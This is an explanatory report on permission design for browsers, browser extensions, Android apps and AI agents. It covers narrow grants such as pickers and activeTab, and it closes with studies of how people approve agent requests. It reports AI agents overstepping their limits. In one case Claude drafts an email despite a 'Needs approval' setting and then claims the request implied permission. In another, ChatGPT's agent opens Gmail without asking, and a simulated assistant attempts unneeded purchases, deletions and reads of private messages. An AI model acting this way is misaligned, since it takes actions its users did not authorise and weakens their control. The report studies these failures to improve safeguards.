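Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt* advises people who design browser features to look for alternatives before adding another prompt. Its best example is a design website that wants to use the fonts on someone's computer. The full list of installed fonts can help identify that computer across the web, a risk few people could work out from a question about fonts. If the browser shows a font picker instead, the site receives only the font the person chooses.

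Choosing a Bluetooth device works for the same reason. The person has to select their headphones anyway, so the step doesn't feel like a security check. A browser extension can likewise gain access to the open page when someone clicks its icon.

Under the guidance, prompts are still reasonable when people can judge whether a feature is useful to them, understand how a site might abuse it, and easily notice when it is in use. Location, the camera and the microphone largely meet these conditions. A good sign that a prompt is reasonable is that people sensibly give different answers to it.

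Chrome has since added its own buttons for these three resources. Google's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes the first, a location button that websites can add to a page. The browser controls the button's wording, requires readable colors and a minimum size, and doesn't let the site make it transparent. A scammer therefore can't relabel it "Play", which solves much of the problem with treating any click as consent.

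Clicking Chrome's button opens the browser's permission prompt unless the site already has permission, whereas the buttons in the 2012 prototype replaced the prompt. If the person blocked the site earlier, clicking lets them reverse that decision without searching through the settings.

Most of the trial results concern these reversals. In *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element*, Viana and Le (2026) report that among people who had first refused Cisco access to their camera or microphone, about 10% later granted it through ordinary prompts, compared with more than 65% through the new button. Google Meet recorded 131% more successful reversals and 17% fewer complaints about microphones not working. In the location trial, the property site Immobiliare.it had 20% more successful requests.

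Like the studies of developers' explanations, these figures measure how often people grant permission, not whether they decide well. The difference matters less for video calls, because someone who clicks a microphone button during a meeting almost certainly wants the others to hear them. It matters more for a property site, where typing the name of a town might work just as well as sharing a location. Viana and Le also don't explain how the companies chose the groups they compared, so the button may not be the only reason the results differed.

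### Making apps use the narrower option

People can choose a narrow option only if they are offered one. Cao and colleagues' figures on foreground-only location suggest that many people will limit an app's access if doing so takes one tap. Selecting photos takes more effort, and people may have to do it again for the next photo.

Google now requires many Android apps to use pickers. Since May 28, 2025, apps in its store may request broad access to photos and videos only if their main functions need it. An earlier version of the policy gave uploading a profile picture and uploading a photo of a check as examples of tasks that don't qualify. Google also requires developers to make a "reasonable effort" to serve people who refuse broad access, for example by offering them a picker.

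These rules leave large exceptions. The earlier version listed social and communication apps, which many people use every day, among those whose use of photos might justify broad access. Under that version, developers couldn't justify keeping broad access by saying they had built their own photo picker, but the current version lets them explain why Android's picker isn't good enough.

Google says similar rules for contacts and precise location will apply from January 27, 2027, to apps built for Android 17 or later. It had planned to enforce them in October 2026. An app that only invites friends or shares files will have to use the contact picker. Developers can still apply for full access for purposes such as backups, blocking unwanted calls, AI-driven personal assistants and finding out which of a person's contacts already use the app. The last of these often involves sending the address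 book to a server, as Path did without permission before 2012.

The location rule has already changed some defaults. Adalo's *New Location Permission Options When Publishing Android Apps* says the app-building company made approximate location the default to comply. Customers who want precise location must now turn it on. One change like this can affect many small apps whose developers never think about permissions, although Adalo doesn't say how many kept the new default.

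Technical pressure can also lead apps to support partial photo access. Firefox for Android added it in version 125. Mozilla's *Implement Granting partial access to photos and videos in Android 14+* shows that a warning in Google's development tools prompted the work, and that an engineer feared the problem might delay support for Android 15.

### Where selection falls short

Some apps need the whole collection. Apple's examples are apps for browsing, editing, taking and backing up photos. Selecting 10,000 photos one at a time would be impractical, and a backup would miss any photos the person forgot to select. Other photo apps only need to add pictures to the library. Apple lets them request permission for that alone, and Android has let apps do it without any permission since Android 10.

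Selection also can't approve work that begins when nobody is using the app. Roesner and colleagues suggested that people could schedule some of this work, for example by allowing a backup every 12 hours, but a schedule wouldn't help an app that has to react to an incoming message. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that apps might not need separate dialogs for resources they mostly use in response to a person's actions, but should get a distinct authorization for background use.

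Apps can also press people to share more. An app with limited photo access can detect that its access is partial and show a screen asking for the rest every time someone opens it. Google's rule requires the app to remain reasonably useful but doesn't require it to stop asking. Pickers are better in this respect because they don't involve a permission. Someone who picks three photos hasn't refused anything, so the app has no partial grant to point to when asking for more.

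Finally, people may share more than they can see. They choose a photo from a thumbnail, but the app also receives the time they took it and the file's name and size, according to Esper, a company that manages Android devices. The file can also contain the coordinates of where it was taken, which Android apps need a separate permission to read. The new contact picker handles this better because it shows people which details of each contact they are about to share. A photo picker could do the same and let people remove the date and location before the app receives the file.

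## How can a browser extension be limited to the page in use?

Browser extensions are small programs that add features such as translating pages, filling in passwords or blocking advertisements. An extension can be given access to only the page a person picks or to every page they open, much as a phone app can be given access to selected photos or the whole library. Access to only the picked page works well for some extensions, but others have to start working before the person could click anything.

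### What a host permission allows

A host permission lets an extension read and change pages on the websites the developer lists in the manifest, a file packaged with the extension. Mozilla's *host_permissions* explains that the extension can run scripts in those pages, observe the requests the browser sends to the sites, and fetch data from them. With a separate "cookies" permission, it can also read the sites' cookies. A cookie often keeps a person logged in, so someone who steals it may be able to enter the account without a password.

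A developer can also request access to all sites at once, including email and banking, which the browser treats like any other website. Encryption doesn't protect these sites, because the extension sees the page after the browser has decrypted it and the person has logged in. The extension could read an open email or change the account number in a transfer form. People grant this access once, when they install the extension (Rijo, 2026, *Browser extension permissions*).

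Some extensions abuse their access. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) describes Chrome and Edge extensions that disabled security controls to inject malicious code and steal login details.

### How common broad access is

*Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) examined extensions in the Chrome and Firefox stores and found that 35.2% requested broad access, such as to all sites or all encrypted sites. Of the extensions with the cookies permission, 54.8% could read every cookie in the browser.

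These figures give each extension equal weight, however many people use it, and most people who use extensions probably have several. If someone installed ten at random, the chance that at least one had broad access would be about 99% (1 − 0.648¹⁰). People don't choose extensions at random, but ten is a realistic number. *Office laptops run more than ten browser add-ons at once* (Rojas, 2026) describes a report in which 52% of workers had more than ten extensions. The report also found that 53% of the extensions used in companies could access passwords and cookies, which doesn't mean that they took any.

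Some extensions request access they don't need. *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) compared the permissions extensions requested with those their code used, and almost half requested more than they used. Most of these had only one or two extra permissions, which the study attributes to careless development, but 192 had at least four. The results are old and aren't limited to host permissions, so they don't show how many extensions could work with access to fewer sites today.

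There is less evidence on what people understand. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) cites a study by Kariryaa and colleagues (2021) of users' general understanding of the data extensions can access and their preferences about it, but gives no figures from the study.

Developers have noticed problems with the warnings themselves. In the discussion *Default host permission grants during installation*, begun by Vincent (2023), the developer Jackie Han wrote that host permissions are hard to explain and that even developers often misunderstand them. Another developer, Cuyler Stuwe, criticized the warning that an extension can "read your browsing history", which Chrome shows for the "tabs" permission, because most people don't think of their open tabs as history. These are opinions, but Stuwe's example shows how a warning can be technically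 defensible and still mislead people.

### Asking at installation or later

Chrome lists an extension's host permissions in a warning before installation. According to Mozilla, the advantages of asking at this point are that people have to answer only once and the developer can rely on having the access. The disadvantage, as with Android's old permission lists, is that people have to decide before they have used the extension.

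Developers can instead declare optional host permissions and request them while the extension is running. A translation tool could start with no access to any site, then request access to one site when the user chooses to have it translated automatically. Chrome accepts such a request only after the user takes an action, such as clicking a button. In *Requesting the right permissions*, Extension Workshop predicts that users will be more likely to agree when they are trying the feature that needs the permission. It also advises developers to keep the rest of the extension working if the user refuses.

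Warnings can also discourage developers from narrowing their access. *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions* (2017) is a developer's account of replacing an extension's access to all websites with access to 193 Google domains. Firefox asked existing users to approve "new permissions" before it would install the update, which made the reduction look like a request for more access, and the developer immediately received a complaint.

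### activeTab, step by step

An extension that works only when someone asks it to can use a permission called activeTab instead. Google describes how it works in Chrome:

1. The developer lists activeTab in the manifest in place of a host permission. Chrome shows no warning for it at installation.
2. The person opens a page on example.com and clicks the extension's icon. They can also use its item in the right-click menu, its keyboard shortcut or its suggestion in the address bar.
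3. The extension gains access to that tab. It can read the page's address and title. If it also has the "scripting" permission, it can run code that reads or changes the page.
4. The person follows a link to example.com/foo, and the extension keeps its access.
5. The person goes to chromium.org or closes the tab, and Chrome ends the access.

The click replaces a prompt, as it does with the trusted buttons that researchers proposed for phones. But the grant covers a whole website in one tab, not just one page (step 4). On a webmail site, a single click could cover every message the person opens in that tab. Google mentions no time limit, so someone who keeps their email open all day may grant a day's access without realizing it.

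Even so, activeTab greatly limits what an attacker could do with a hijacked extension. Google's example is a web clipper, which saves articles. A hijacked clipper with access to all sites could read everything the person opened, but with activeTab the attacker would have to wait for the person to click the clipper and would get only that tab.

### Limits that people set themselves

The developer decides whether to use activeTab. Since Chrome 70, released in 2018, people have also been able to restrict an extension that requested more. The Chromium Blog justified the new controls by saying that host permissions had led to "a broad range of misuse", some of it unintentional. Google's *User controls for host permissions* describes three settings:

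- **On click.** The extension works much as it would with activeTab, but only on sites it requested. Google's current help page calls this setting "On select".
- **On specific sites.** The extension runs automatically on the sites the person has chosen and needs a click on the others it requested.
- **On all sites.** The extension runs automatically on every site it requested. For one that requested a single site, this setting is narrower than it sounds.

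Chrome marks an extension's icon when the extension requests access to the open page. People may not see the mark if the icon is hidden in a menu. This is one reason to welcome an experiment in Chrome 153 that places icons on the toolbar by default.

Google's *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* (2024) also introduced a way for a restricted extension to ask for access. Chrome shows the word "Allow" in the toolbar and removes the request when the person moves to another site. Choosing "Allow" in the extensions menu gives the extension standing access to the site, whereas clicking the extension's icon gives it access only for that visit. People could easily confuse these two actions.

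For extensions in the current format, Manifest V3, Mozilla removed host permissions from Firefox's installation prompt in version 100 and put them back in version 127. If a later update requests more sites, Firefox doesn't show them to the user. Safari doesn't list host permissions at installation. According to an answer in the forum thread *Opt-in permissions for MV3 extensions*, Firefox users can revoke any host permission from a Manifest V3 extension, whereas with the older format they could revoke only the optional ones. Mozilla therefore advises developers to check right after installation which permissions their extension has.

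### A translation tool, a password manager and an ad blocker

Suppose someone reads a Portuguese news site, clicks a translation tool and then opens their bank's website in the same tab. With the "on click" setting, the tool can read the article but not the bank page. This causes the person little inconvenience, because they know when they need a translation and the page is already open when they click.

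An ad blocker that inspects the browser's requests needs access before the page loads. By the time the person can click its icon, the page has requested the advertisements, and the advertisers may have recorded the visit. Chrome can give the blocker access after the click, but the person then has to refresh the page for it to intercept those requests. Someone who visits 40 websites in a day would have to click and refresh on each one, and the first load of every site would still be unprotected.

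A password manager loses some functions if it can access a page only after the user clicks its icon. It can still fill in a saved password, though the extra click is inconvenient. But if the user creates an account without clicking the icon first, the password manager can't see the new password and offer to save it.

| | On click | On specific sites | On all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation tool | Works when needed | Can translate chosen sites automatically | Can also read email and bank pages |
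| Password manager | Fills in passwords after a click, but may miss new ones | Works automatically on chosen sites | Works everywhere |
| Ad blocker | Acts too late on the first load | Protects only on chosen sites | Works everywhere |

Click-based access can also fail without any visible sign. If an extension tries to read a cookie or fetch data in the background from a site it can't access, the attempt fails with an error, but Chrome doesn't mark the icon because the request doesn't belong to any open tab. Even the translation tool could break this way if it relies on a host permission to contact its own translation server. Google recommends optional permissions for such cases.

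The three settings therefore do little to protect people from a dishonest ad blocker developer, because the only setting that lets an ad blocker work properly on every site also lets it read everything on those sites. People have to trust the developer or go without an ad blocker. The settings are much more useful for tools that people use occasionally.

### Which setting should be the default?

Chrome still gives a new extension access to every site it requests, although Google has considered changing this for years. In November 2020, Google's Simeon Vincent confirmed to Howard (2020), in *A question about &lt;all_urls&gt; host permissions in MV3*, that new installations would start with click-based access. Work on the interface then took longer than planned. By May 2023, Google was showing designs with "on all sites" already selected, and its extensions team said it had not decided on a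 default.

The plan has now returned in Chrome Canary, an experimental version of the browser, where Google is testing a choice at installation with click-based access as the default, according to Pixel Magazine's *Chrome prepara mudança séria nas permissões das extensões* (2026). Google has not said when the change will reach the ordinary version. The article warns that ad blockers and password managers will seem broken to people who keep the default, and that the question appears only once.

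In the 2023 discussion, the developer Uladzimir Yankovich wanted to be able to make access to certain sites mandatory. He argued that people who have never used an extension have no basis for choosing its access. Vincent, who had left Google by then, replied that this was a reason to grant no sites at installation, and suggested trying a new extension on a few unimportant websites first. Vincent has the better argument, since a person who doesn't know enough to restrict an extension shouldn't be expected to trust it with their email. Yankovich later agreed that making all host permissions optional would be fair to everyone.

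Developers could still undermine such a change. Stuwe proposed requesting permissions on a welcome page after installation and blocking the extension's features until people accept a minimum set. The developer can explain each request on that page, but if the minimum is access to all sites, people again have to accept everything or give up the extension.

It is unclear how many people narrow an extension's access today. Vincent asked Google whether it would publish how many Canary users changed the setting, and Oliver Dunk of the extensions team said it was too early to commit to sharing any figures. In *The new extensions menu is unwieldy due to overabundance of extraneous info* (woxxom, 2025), a developer estimated that users need to adjust site access in only 0.001% of their interactions with extensions. This is a guess, and it is a share of interactions, not of people. A useful count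 would also separate people who kept a narrower setting from those who switched back when the extension stopped working.

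## What do "Allow once" and "Always allow" cover when an AI agent asks?

An AI agent chooses its actions as it goes, whereas a browser extension runs code that its developer wrote in advance. When someone types "tidy up my inbox", the agent's language model decides which messages to read, move or delete.

The model acts through tools, such as an email service or a command line. Each use of a tool, such as deleting one message, is a tool call. The model names the tool and fills in the details, then the agent's software runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next call. One request can lead to dozens of calls. The permission check happens after the model chooses a call and before the software runs it. Anthropic says in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the software enforces permission rules, not the model, so telling the model to be careful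 may affect what it tries without changing what the software allows.

Agents often use the same labels as phones, but with less clear meanings. On an iPhone, "Allow Once" ends shortly after the person leaves the app. An agent has no such obvious stopping point, so "once" may mean one tool call, one task or one session. For example, Anthropic says that when Claude works in a team's shared channel, choosing "Allow" starts a whole task, during which Claude uses the person's connected accounts as needed. "Always" may apply to a tool, a type of command, a folder, a website or an account, and sometimes to every future conversation.

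### What current agents remember

Anthropic makes a coding agent, a chat assistant, a browser agent and a desktop agent, and what an approval covers differs greatly among them.

Suppose Claude Code wants to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The person can answer "Yes" for this one command, or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, so the second answer also covers the same command with other options. It applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, the folder that holds the project's code. But if the person tells Claude Code not to ask again before editing files, that approval ends with the session.

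Command patterns can also cover more than they seem to. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that a rule allowing `devbox run *` approves anything started through that program, including a command that deletes the whole folder. Claude Code now offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. Otherwise, people can approve the command once or write a rule themselves. Phone makers could have applied this good principle to Android's contacts permission, which covered more than its prompt mentioned.

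Google's coding agent in Android Studio uses broader grants. Google's *Manage agent permissions* recommends "Allow" for one-time tasks and "Always allow" for trusted, repeated ones. Granting a high-level permission, such as writing files, also approves all related tools. This reduces the number of prompts, but one answer may cover tools the person has never seen the agent use.

In a chat assistant, approvals usually apply to the tools of a connected account. Claude has three settings for each tool or group of tools: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Someone can let it search their email but block it from sending any. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes a similar system with an "Always allow" switch for each function, and recommends manual approval for functions that change or send data until people trust the connection. These settings limit which actions the agent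 can take but not which items it can act on, so "Always allow" for a deletion tool covers every message the tool can reach.

A browser agent's approvals apply to individual websites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes "Allow this action", which covers a single action, and "Always allow actions on this site". The second still requires separate approval for a few actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. On a webmail site, it covers both reading and moving messages. Some actions, including making purchases and permanently deleting emails, are prohibited whatever the person chooses.

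One version of the browser agent instead shows a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. Once the person approves the plan, the agent can work within those limits, but it still asks before sensitive actions. This approval is closer to what the person has decided, because they wanted one task done and may have no view about the website in general.

Claude Cowork, the desktop agent, works in folders people connect to it and can use their online accounts. For tools that change data in those accounts, people can approve one task or choose "Allow for all tasks". The second option is off by default in organizations. Anthropic says that if an administrator leaves it off, Cowork ignores any lasting approvals people saved earlier for these tools.

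| Agent and action | What the broader answer covers | How long it lasts | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, running commands | Commands that match a pattern, in one repository | No end date | Remove the rule with the /permissions command |
| Claude Code, editing files | Further file edits | Until the session ends | End the session |
| Claude chat, connected accounts | One tool or group of tools | No end date | Change the setting or disconnect the account |
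| Claude in Chrome | Most actions on one website | No end date | Revoke the site in the extension's settings |
| Claude Cowork, connected accounts | One tool, in all tasks | No end date | In organizations, an administrator can override it |

Cowork can also control the mouse and keyboard. It asks permission for each application and, according to Anthropic, asks once per session before taking over the full screen on a Mac. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that the agent can then reach files outside the connected folders through the applications it has permission to use. A person who connects only one folder may not realize this. Cowork also normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but that protection doesn't apply when it controls the mouse and keyboard.

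The meaning of a setting can also depend on the agent's mode. In Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, the model reviews each action for safety instead of asking the person. It skips this review for account tools set to "Always allow", unless the service has marked the tool as destructive. So someone who chose "Always allow" only to avoid prompts may also lose the automated check after switching to this mode. Hartherz, in *Claude*, a short setup guide for developers, points out that in auto mode even "Needs approval" counts as allowed.

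### When the setting and the access differ

Documentation describes how permissions should work. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested how they worked in five products in May and June 2026: Claude's chat assistant, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. For each product, they granted a few permissions where they could, gave the agent tasks under every available setting, and then revoked the access and tried again. They found several mismatches:

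- **Claude's chat assistant.** With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the system had marked the call as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July.
- **Claude Cowork.** Once they had let it delete files in a folder, they found no way in the app to withdraw the permission. A new session started without it, but the old one stayed in the app's history and could still delete files when reopened.
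- **ChatGPT's agent mode.** It used a remote browser with no permission settings at all. It opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every such action.

An unwanted draft does little harm, but the first finding still matters because someone who selects "Needs approval" reasonably expects to be asked every time. When the researchers asked why no prompt had appeared, Claude replied that their request had implied permission. That explanation may not be reliable, since a model can't necessarily report why the software around it skipped a prompt. Even if it is right, the researchers had chosen a setting that seemed to rule out inferring permission this way.

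The researchers found no way to turn the behavior off except by withdrawing access to the tool. Anthropic may have fixed it since, and now refers users to instructions for making Claude ask before each use of a specific account tool, in both chat and Cowork. The instructions should help people who find them, but the need for them suggests that "Needs approval" alone may still not mean "always ask".

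The Cowork problem is harder to judge. Since October 6, new tasks on Anthropic's individual plans have run on the company's servers, so many people no longer use the setup the researchers tested. Anthropic's current safety guide says people must select "Allow" before Cowork permanently deletes files, but it doesn't explain how to withdraw that permission. The ChatGPT findings are also from mid-2026, and OpenAI may have changed the product since then.

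Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems that researchers and developers had proposed for managing agent permissions. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. Two of those allowed it only between sessions, so only four clearly let someone correct a mistake while the agent is still working. Two other systems adjusted their rules based on a person's answers but offered no way to undo the adjustment.

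Some of these systems are prototypes whose designers may have left a settings screen for later. The omission is still serious, because the phone studies found that people often give answers that don't suit later requests. The commercial agents did better, despite the problems with Cowork. In Claude Code, for example, removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next tool call, even mid-task.

### An agent asks to delete a message

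Suppose an agent tidying an inbox asks to delete a shop's newsletters. The mailbox holds 10,000 messages, 1,200 of them in a folder called Promotions. The shop sent 60 of those 1,200, and the person wants to delete the 40 oldest. The table shows how many messages the agent could delete by mistake under different grants.

| Grant | Existing messages at risk | Does it cover new messages? |
|---|---|---|
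| Delete this message | 1 | No |
| Always allow deletion | 10,000 | Yes, all of them |
| Delete messages in Promotions | 1,200 | Yes, in that folder |
| Delete this shop's messages in Promotions | 60 | Yes, from this shop in that folder |
| The same, but at most 40 messages | 40 | Yes, until it has deleted 40 |
| The same, for this task only and until 6 p.m. | 40 | Only until the task ends or 6 p.m. |

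"Always allow deletion" covers far more than the decision the person has just made. They were thinking about a newsletter, but the grant also applies to tax documents and family letters. It would still be in force a year later, when they ask the agent to free up some space and it interprets the request too broadly.

The folder and sender limits keep the agent away from unrelated messages. The number limit restricts the damage but doesn't control which messages the agent deletes, so the agent could still delete the 40 newest newsletters instead of the 40 oldest. The task and time limits prevent the agent from using the grant later for a purpose the person never considered.

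Some of these limits are easy to get around. If the agent may also move messages between folders, it can move a tax document into Promotions. The folder limit alone would then let it delete the document, but the sender limit would still prevent this. A designer therefore has to consider what grants allow in combination.

Approving one call at a time is the narrowest option only if each call deletes one message. If the email tool accepts a list, a single "Allow once" could delete 500 messages. If each call deletes only one, the person has to answer 40 prompts and will probably stop reading them well before the end because of habituation. The last grant in the table needs only one prompt, but it is longer and has five limits to check.

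How much effort to put into making a grant precise also depends on what "delete" means. If the agent only moves messages to the trash, the person can restore them for a while, so a fairly broad grant may be reasonable. Emptying the trash is much harder to undo, so it should require a separate permission.

### How software can check narrower grants

A grant limited to one shop's newsletters is useful only if the software can tell which messages it covers. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that can check such limits. Each permission combines an action with a set of items, which the application arranges in a hierarchy. A calendar might divide its events by year, month and day. In one demonstration, the agent had permission to read the calendar for June 2026. The system blocked it from reading July and from adding an event on June 29.

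An email application could use folders, senders and messages in the same way. The check would work as follows:

1. The agent makes a call to delete message 812.
2. AC4A intercepts the call, and the email application works out which permission it needs. In this case, it is permission to delete message 812, from this shop, in Promotions.
3. AC4A subtracts the person's existing grants from what the call needs. A grant to delete this shop's messages in Promotions covers everything, so nothing remains and the call goes ahead.
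4. If message 812 is in a folder called Receipts, the grant doesn't cover it. AC4A blocks the call and shows the person which permission is missing.

The system checks each action separately, so permission to read a message never lets an agent delete it. But an application can define an action too broadly. Many applications would treat changing and deleting as a single "write" action. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a person grants write access to a date in their calendar so that the agent can change one event, and the agent later uses it to delete another event on the same day.

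AC4A could enforce the folder and sender limits, but not the other three. Its permissions last until somebody removes them, and it has no single-use grants and no general way to set conditions on amounts. To allow purchases below $200, an application would have to define them as a separate type of item. This is a little frustrating, because AC4A already identifies the items, which is harder than adding a clock for time limits or a counter for basic limits on numbers.

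Removing a permission may not end the access it gave. If someone has allowed an agent to delete all mail and separately allowed it to delete mail in Promotions, removing the Promotions permission changes nothing. AC4A warns people when they add a permission that an existing one already covers, but if they add the narrower one first, it keeps both.

Developers have to describe which items each tool call or part of a web page involves. Sharma and Grossman consider this the system's most significant practical limitation. If a description is wrong, the system may block harmless calls or allow ones it should have stopped. On web pages, anything without a description stays visible to the agent.

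People also have more permissions to grant. Booking a flight in the demonstration required separate permissions to read the calendar, view flights, book one particular flight and read a credit card. Adding the trip to the calendar would require a fifth. AC4A can reduce this work by letting people describe a permission in ordinary language. A model then turns the description into a formal permission for them to review.

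Another setting, called YOLO, adds whatever permissions the agent needs without asking the user. Sharma and Grossman describe it as "not secure at all", apart from the record it keeps. They demonstrated AC4A on a game and a travel booking but didn't study users, so it is unclear whether people would choose sensible limits or approve whatever the model suggested.

### When can an agent reuse an approval?

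Narrow grants would be tiresome if every tool call needed a new one. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, that several calls can carry out a single decision. A new call doesn't need new approval if it falls within that decision and the conditions of the approval still hold. For example, someone who has approved deleting 40 of a shop's newsletters shouldn't have to answer 40 prompts. This method applies limits the person has already accepted, whereas the classifiers that researchers tried on phones guessed what the person would say.

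In the inbox example, the software would have to check several conditions before each deletion:

- The message is in the right folder and from the right sender.
- The agent hasn't used up its 40 deletions.
- The task is still running, and it isn't yet 6 p.m.
- The person hasn't revoked the grant.
- The email tool still does what it did when the person approved its use.

The last condition is easy to overlook because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a tool can start sending data to another company without any change to its name or the information it accepts. An approval given before the change shouldn't automatically cover the new behavior.

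Counting is harder when the agent gives parts of the task to other agents. If two agents may each delete 40 messages, they can delete 80 in total without either exceeding its own limit. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared count from which each agent reserves its part before acting. The system has to check the count and make the reservation in one step, so that two agents can't both claim the last deletion.

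Retries cause a similar problem. Suppose the email service doesn't respond to a deletion request. Repeating a request to delete message 812 is harmless, because that message can only be deleted once. But if the request was to delete the ten oldest newsletters and the first attempt worked, a second would delete ten more. Until the service confirms what happened, it is safer to count those ten as deleted, though the agent may then reach its limit too early and have to ask the person again. Revoking the grant at this point would prevent the second attempt but might not stop the first, which the service may already be carrying out.

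The limits on a permission can also be lost between the agent and the service. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a person allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then gives the agent a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service correctly accepts the credential, but would also accept it for a message to Bob.

Zhou and Zhang require the effects that the credentials and checks allow to be a subset of the effects that the person approved. If the inbox agent's credential specifies only "delete mail", it allows all 10,000 deletions. The agent's own software then has to enforce the folder, sender, number and time limits before each request reaches the email service, because the service has no record of them.

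## How do people decide when an AI agent asks?

Software can enforce narrow limits on an agent, but people still have to choose the limits and answer the requests that fall outside them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people do this under three permission systems. People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection of the three. Most of their rules made the agent ask first, and they usually approved its requests.

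### One simulated day, three permission systems

In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant sorted out an inbox and a calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. It attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the person's private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

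Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions. One group allowed or denied each of the 18. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, and eight ran automatically. Participants in that group decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.

People in the third group set standing rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

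| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the order of the actions, Yan estimates that people who set their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 15 points less than the model review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The other two groups let through 94% and 97% of the necessary actions, so their better results didn't come from refusing everything.

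The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Together, these people faced 245 attempts at overreach:

- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 run automatically.
- "Ask" rules produced 199 prompts, of which participants approved 133 and refused 66.

Participants had manually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The "ask" setting only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

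In the clearest example, the assistant tried to read bank transactions and private messages it didn't need. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both without hindering the task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests.

Still, "ask" was a reasonable choice for people who didn't know what the assistant would try. A "never" rule for spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the task required, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. Before setting the rules, participants judged two examples from each category. They judged the two examples differently in 66 of the 140 cases, and chose "ask" in 53 of those. Many people wanted more specific rules, but the system allowed only one rule for each category, such as spending or deletion.

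### Why did people with their own rules approve more?

The "ask" rules explain why so many decisions were sent back to participants, but not why these participants then approved each of the seven overreach actions at a higher rate than any other group did.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Own rules, when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
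| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already allowed or blocked the request, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of overreach still went ahead in the third group when automatic decisions are included.

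Habituation is also an unlikely explanation, because people who were asked to approve every action saw many more prompts and refused more. The third group, who had their own rules, didn't rush either. Yan's totals work out to about nine seconds per prompt for them and about eight for people who were asked about every action.

Perhaps people who had set rules felt protected and treated a prompt as a sign that the rules were working. The instructions may also have mattered, because they told the second group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which is a hint to be careful. In the third group, a prompt meant only that the action belonged to a certain category. The study didn't test either explanation.

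Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant minded. Nearly everyone approved the assistant's call to the airport, which many travelers would welcome. Without that action, approval rates were still 32%, 40% and 61%, so the gap doesn't depend on counting the call as overreach.

Other approvals are harder to defend. Participants with their own rules received 56 prompts about kinds of overreach they had earlier said the assistant should never commit, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered, or found a specific, helpful-sounding request harder to refuse than an abstract one.

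The experiment was artificial. Participants finished in about 11 minutes, and none of their own money or messages were at risk. Assignment was only partly random, because after the first 100 submissions Yan put all new recruits in the third group to make the group sizes more equal. The result is similar without these later recruits. The gap between people with their own rules and people asked to approve every action is then 25 points instead of 20, but that analysis includes only 16 people with their own rules.

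The three systems also differed in several ways at once, including who made the rules, when people decided and which actions they saw. The study is therefore good evidence against this design, with its four broad categories, but it doesn't show that people are always worse off when they write their own rules.

Yan's model flagged every case of overreach, which may also have made model review look better than it would in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier in its coding agent missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

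Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups, so the people with the weakest protection had no sense that anything was wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed faulty code when it caused a visible failure, but they often missed defects that passed the available checks, while remaining highly confident. An unwise approval usually causes no visible failure either, at least not right away.

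### What software developers say they do

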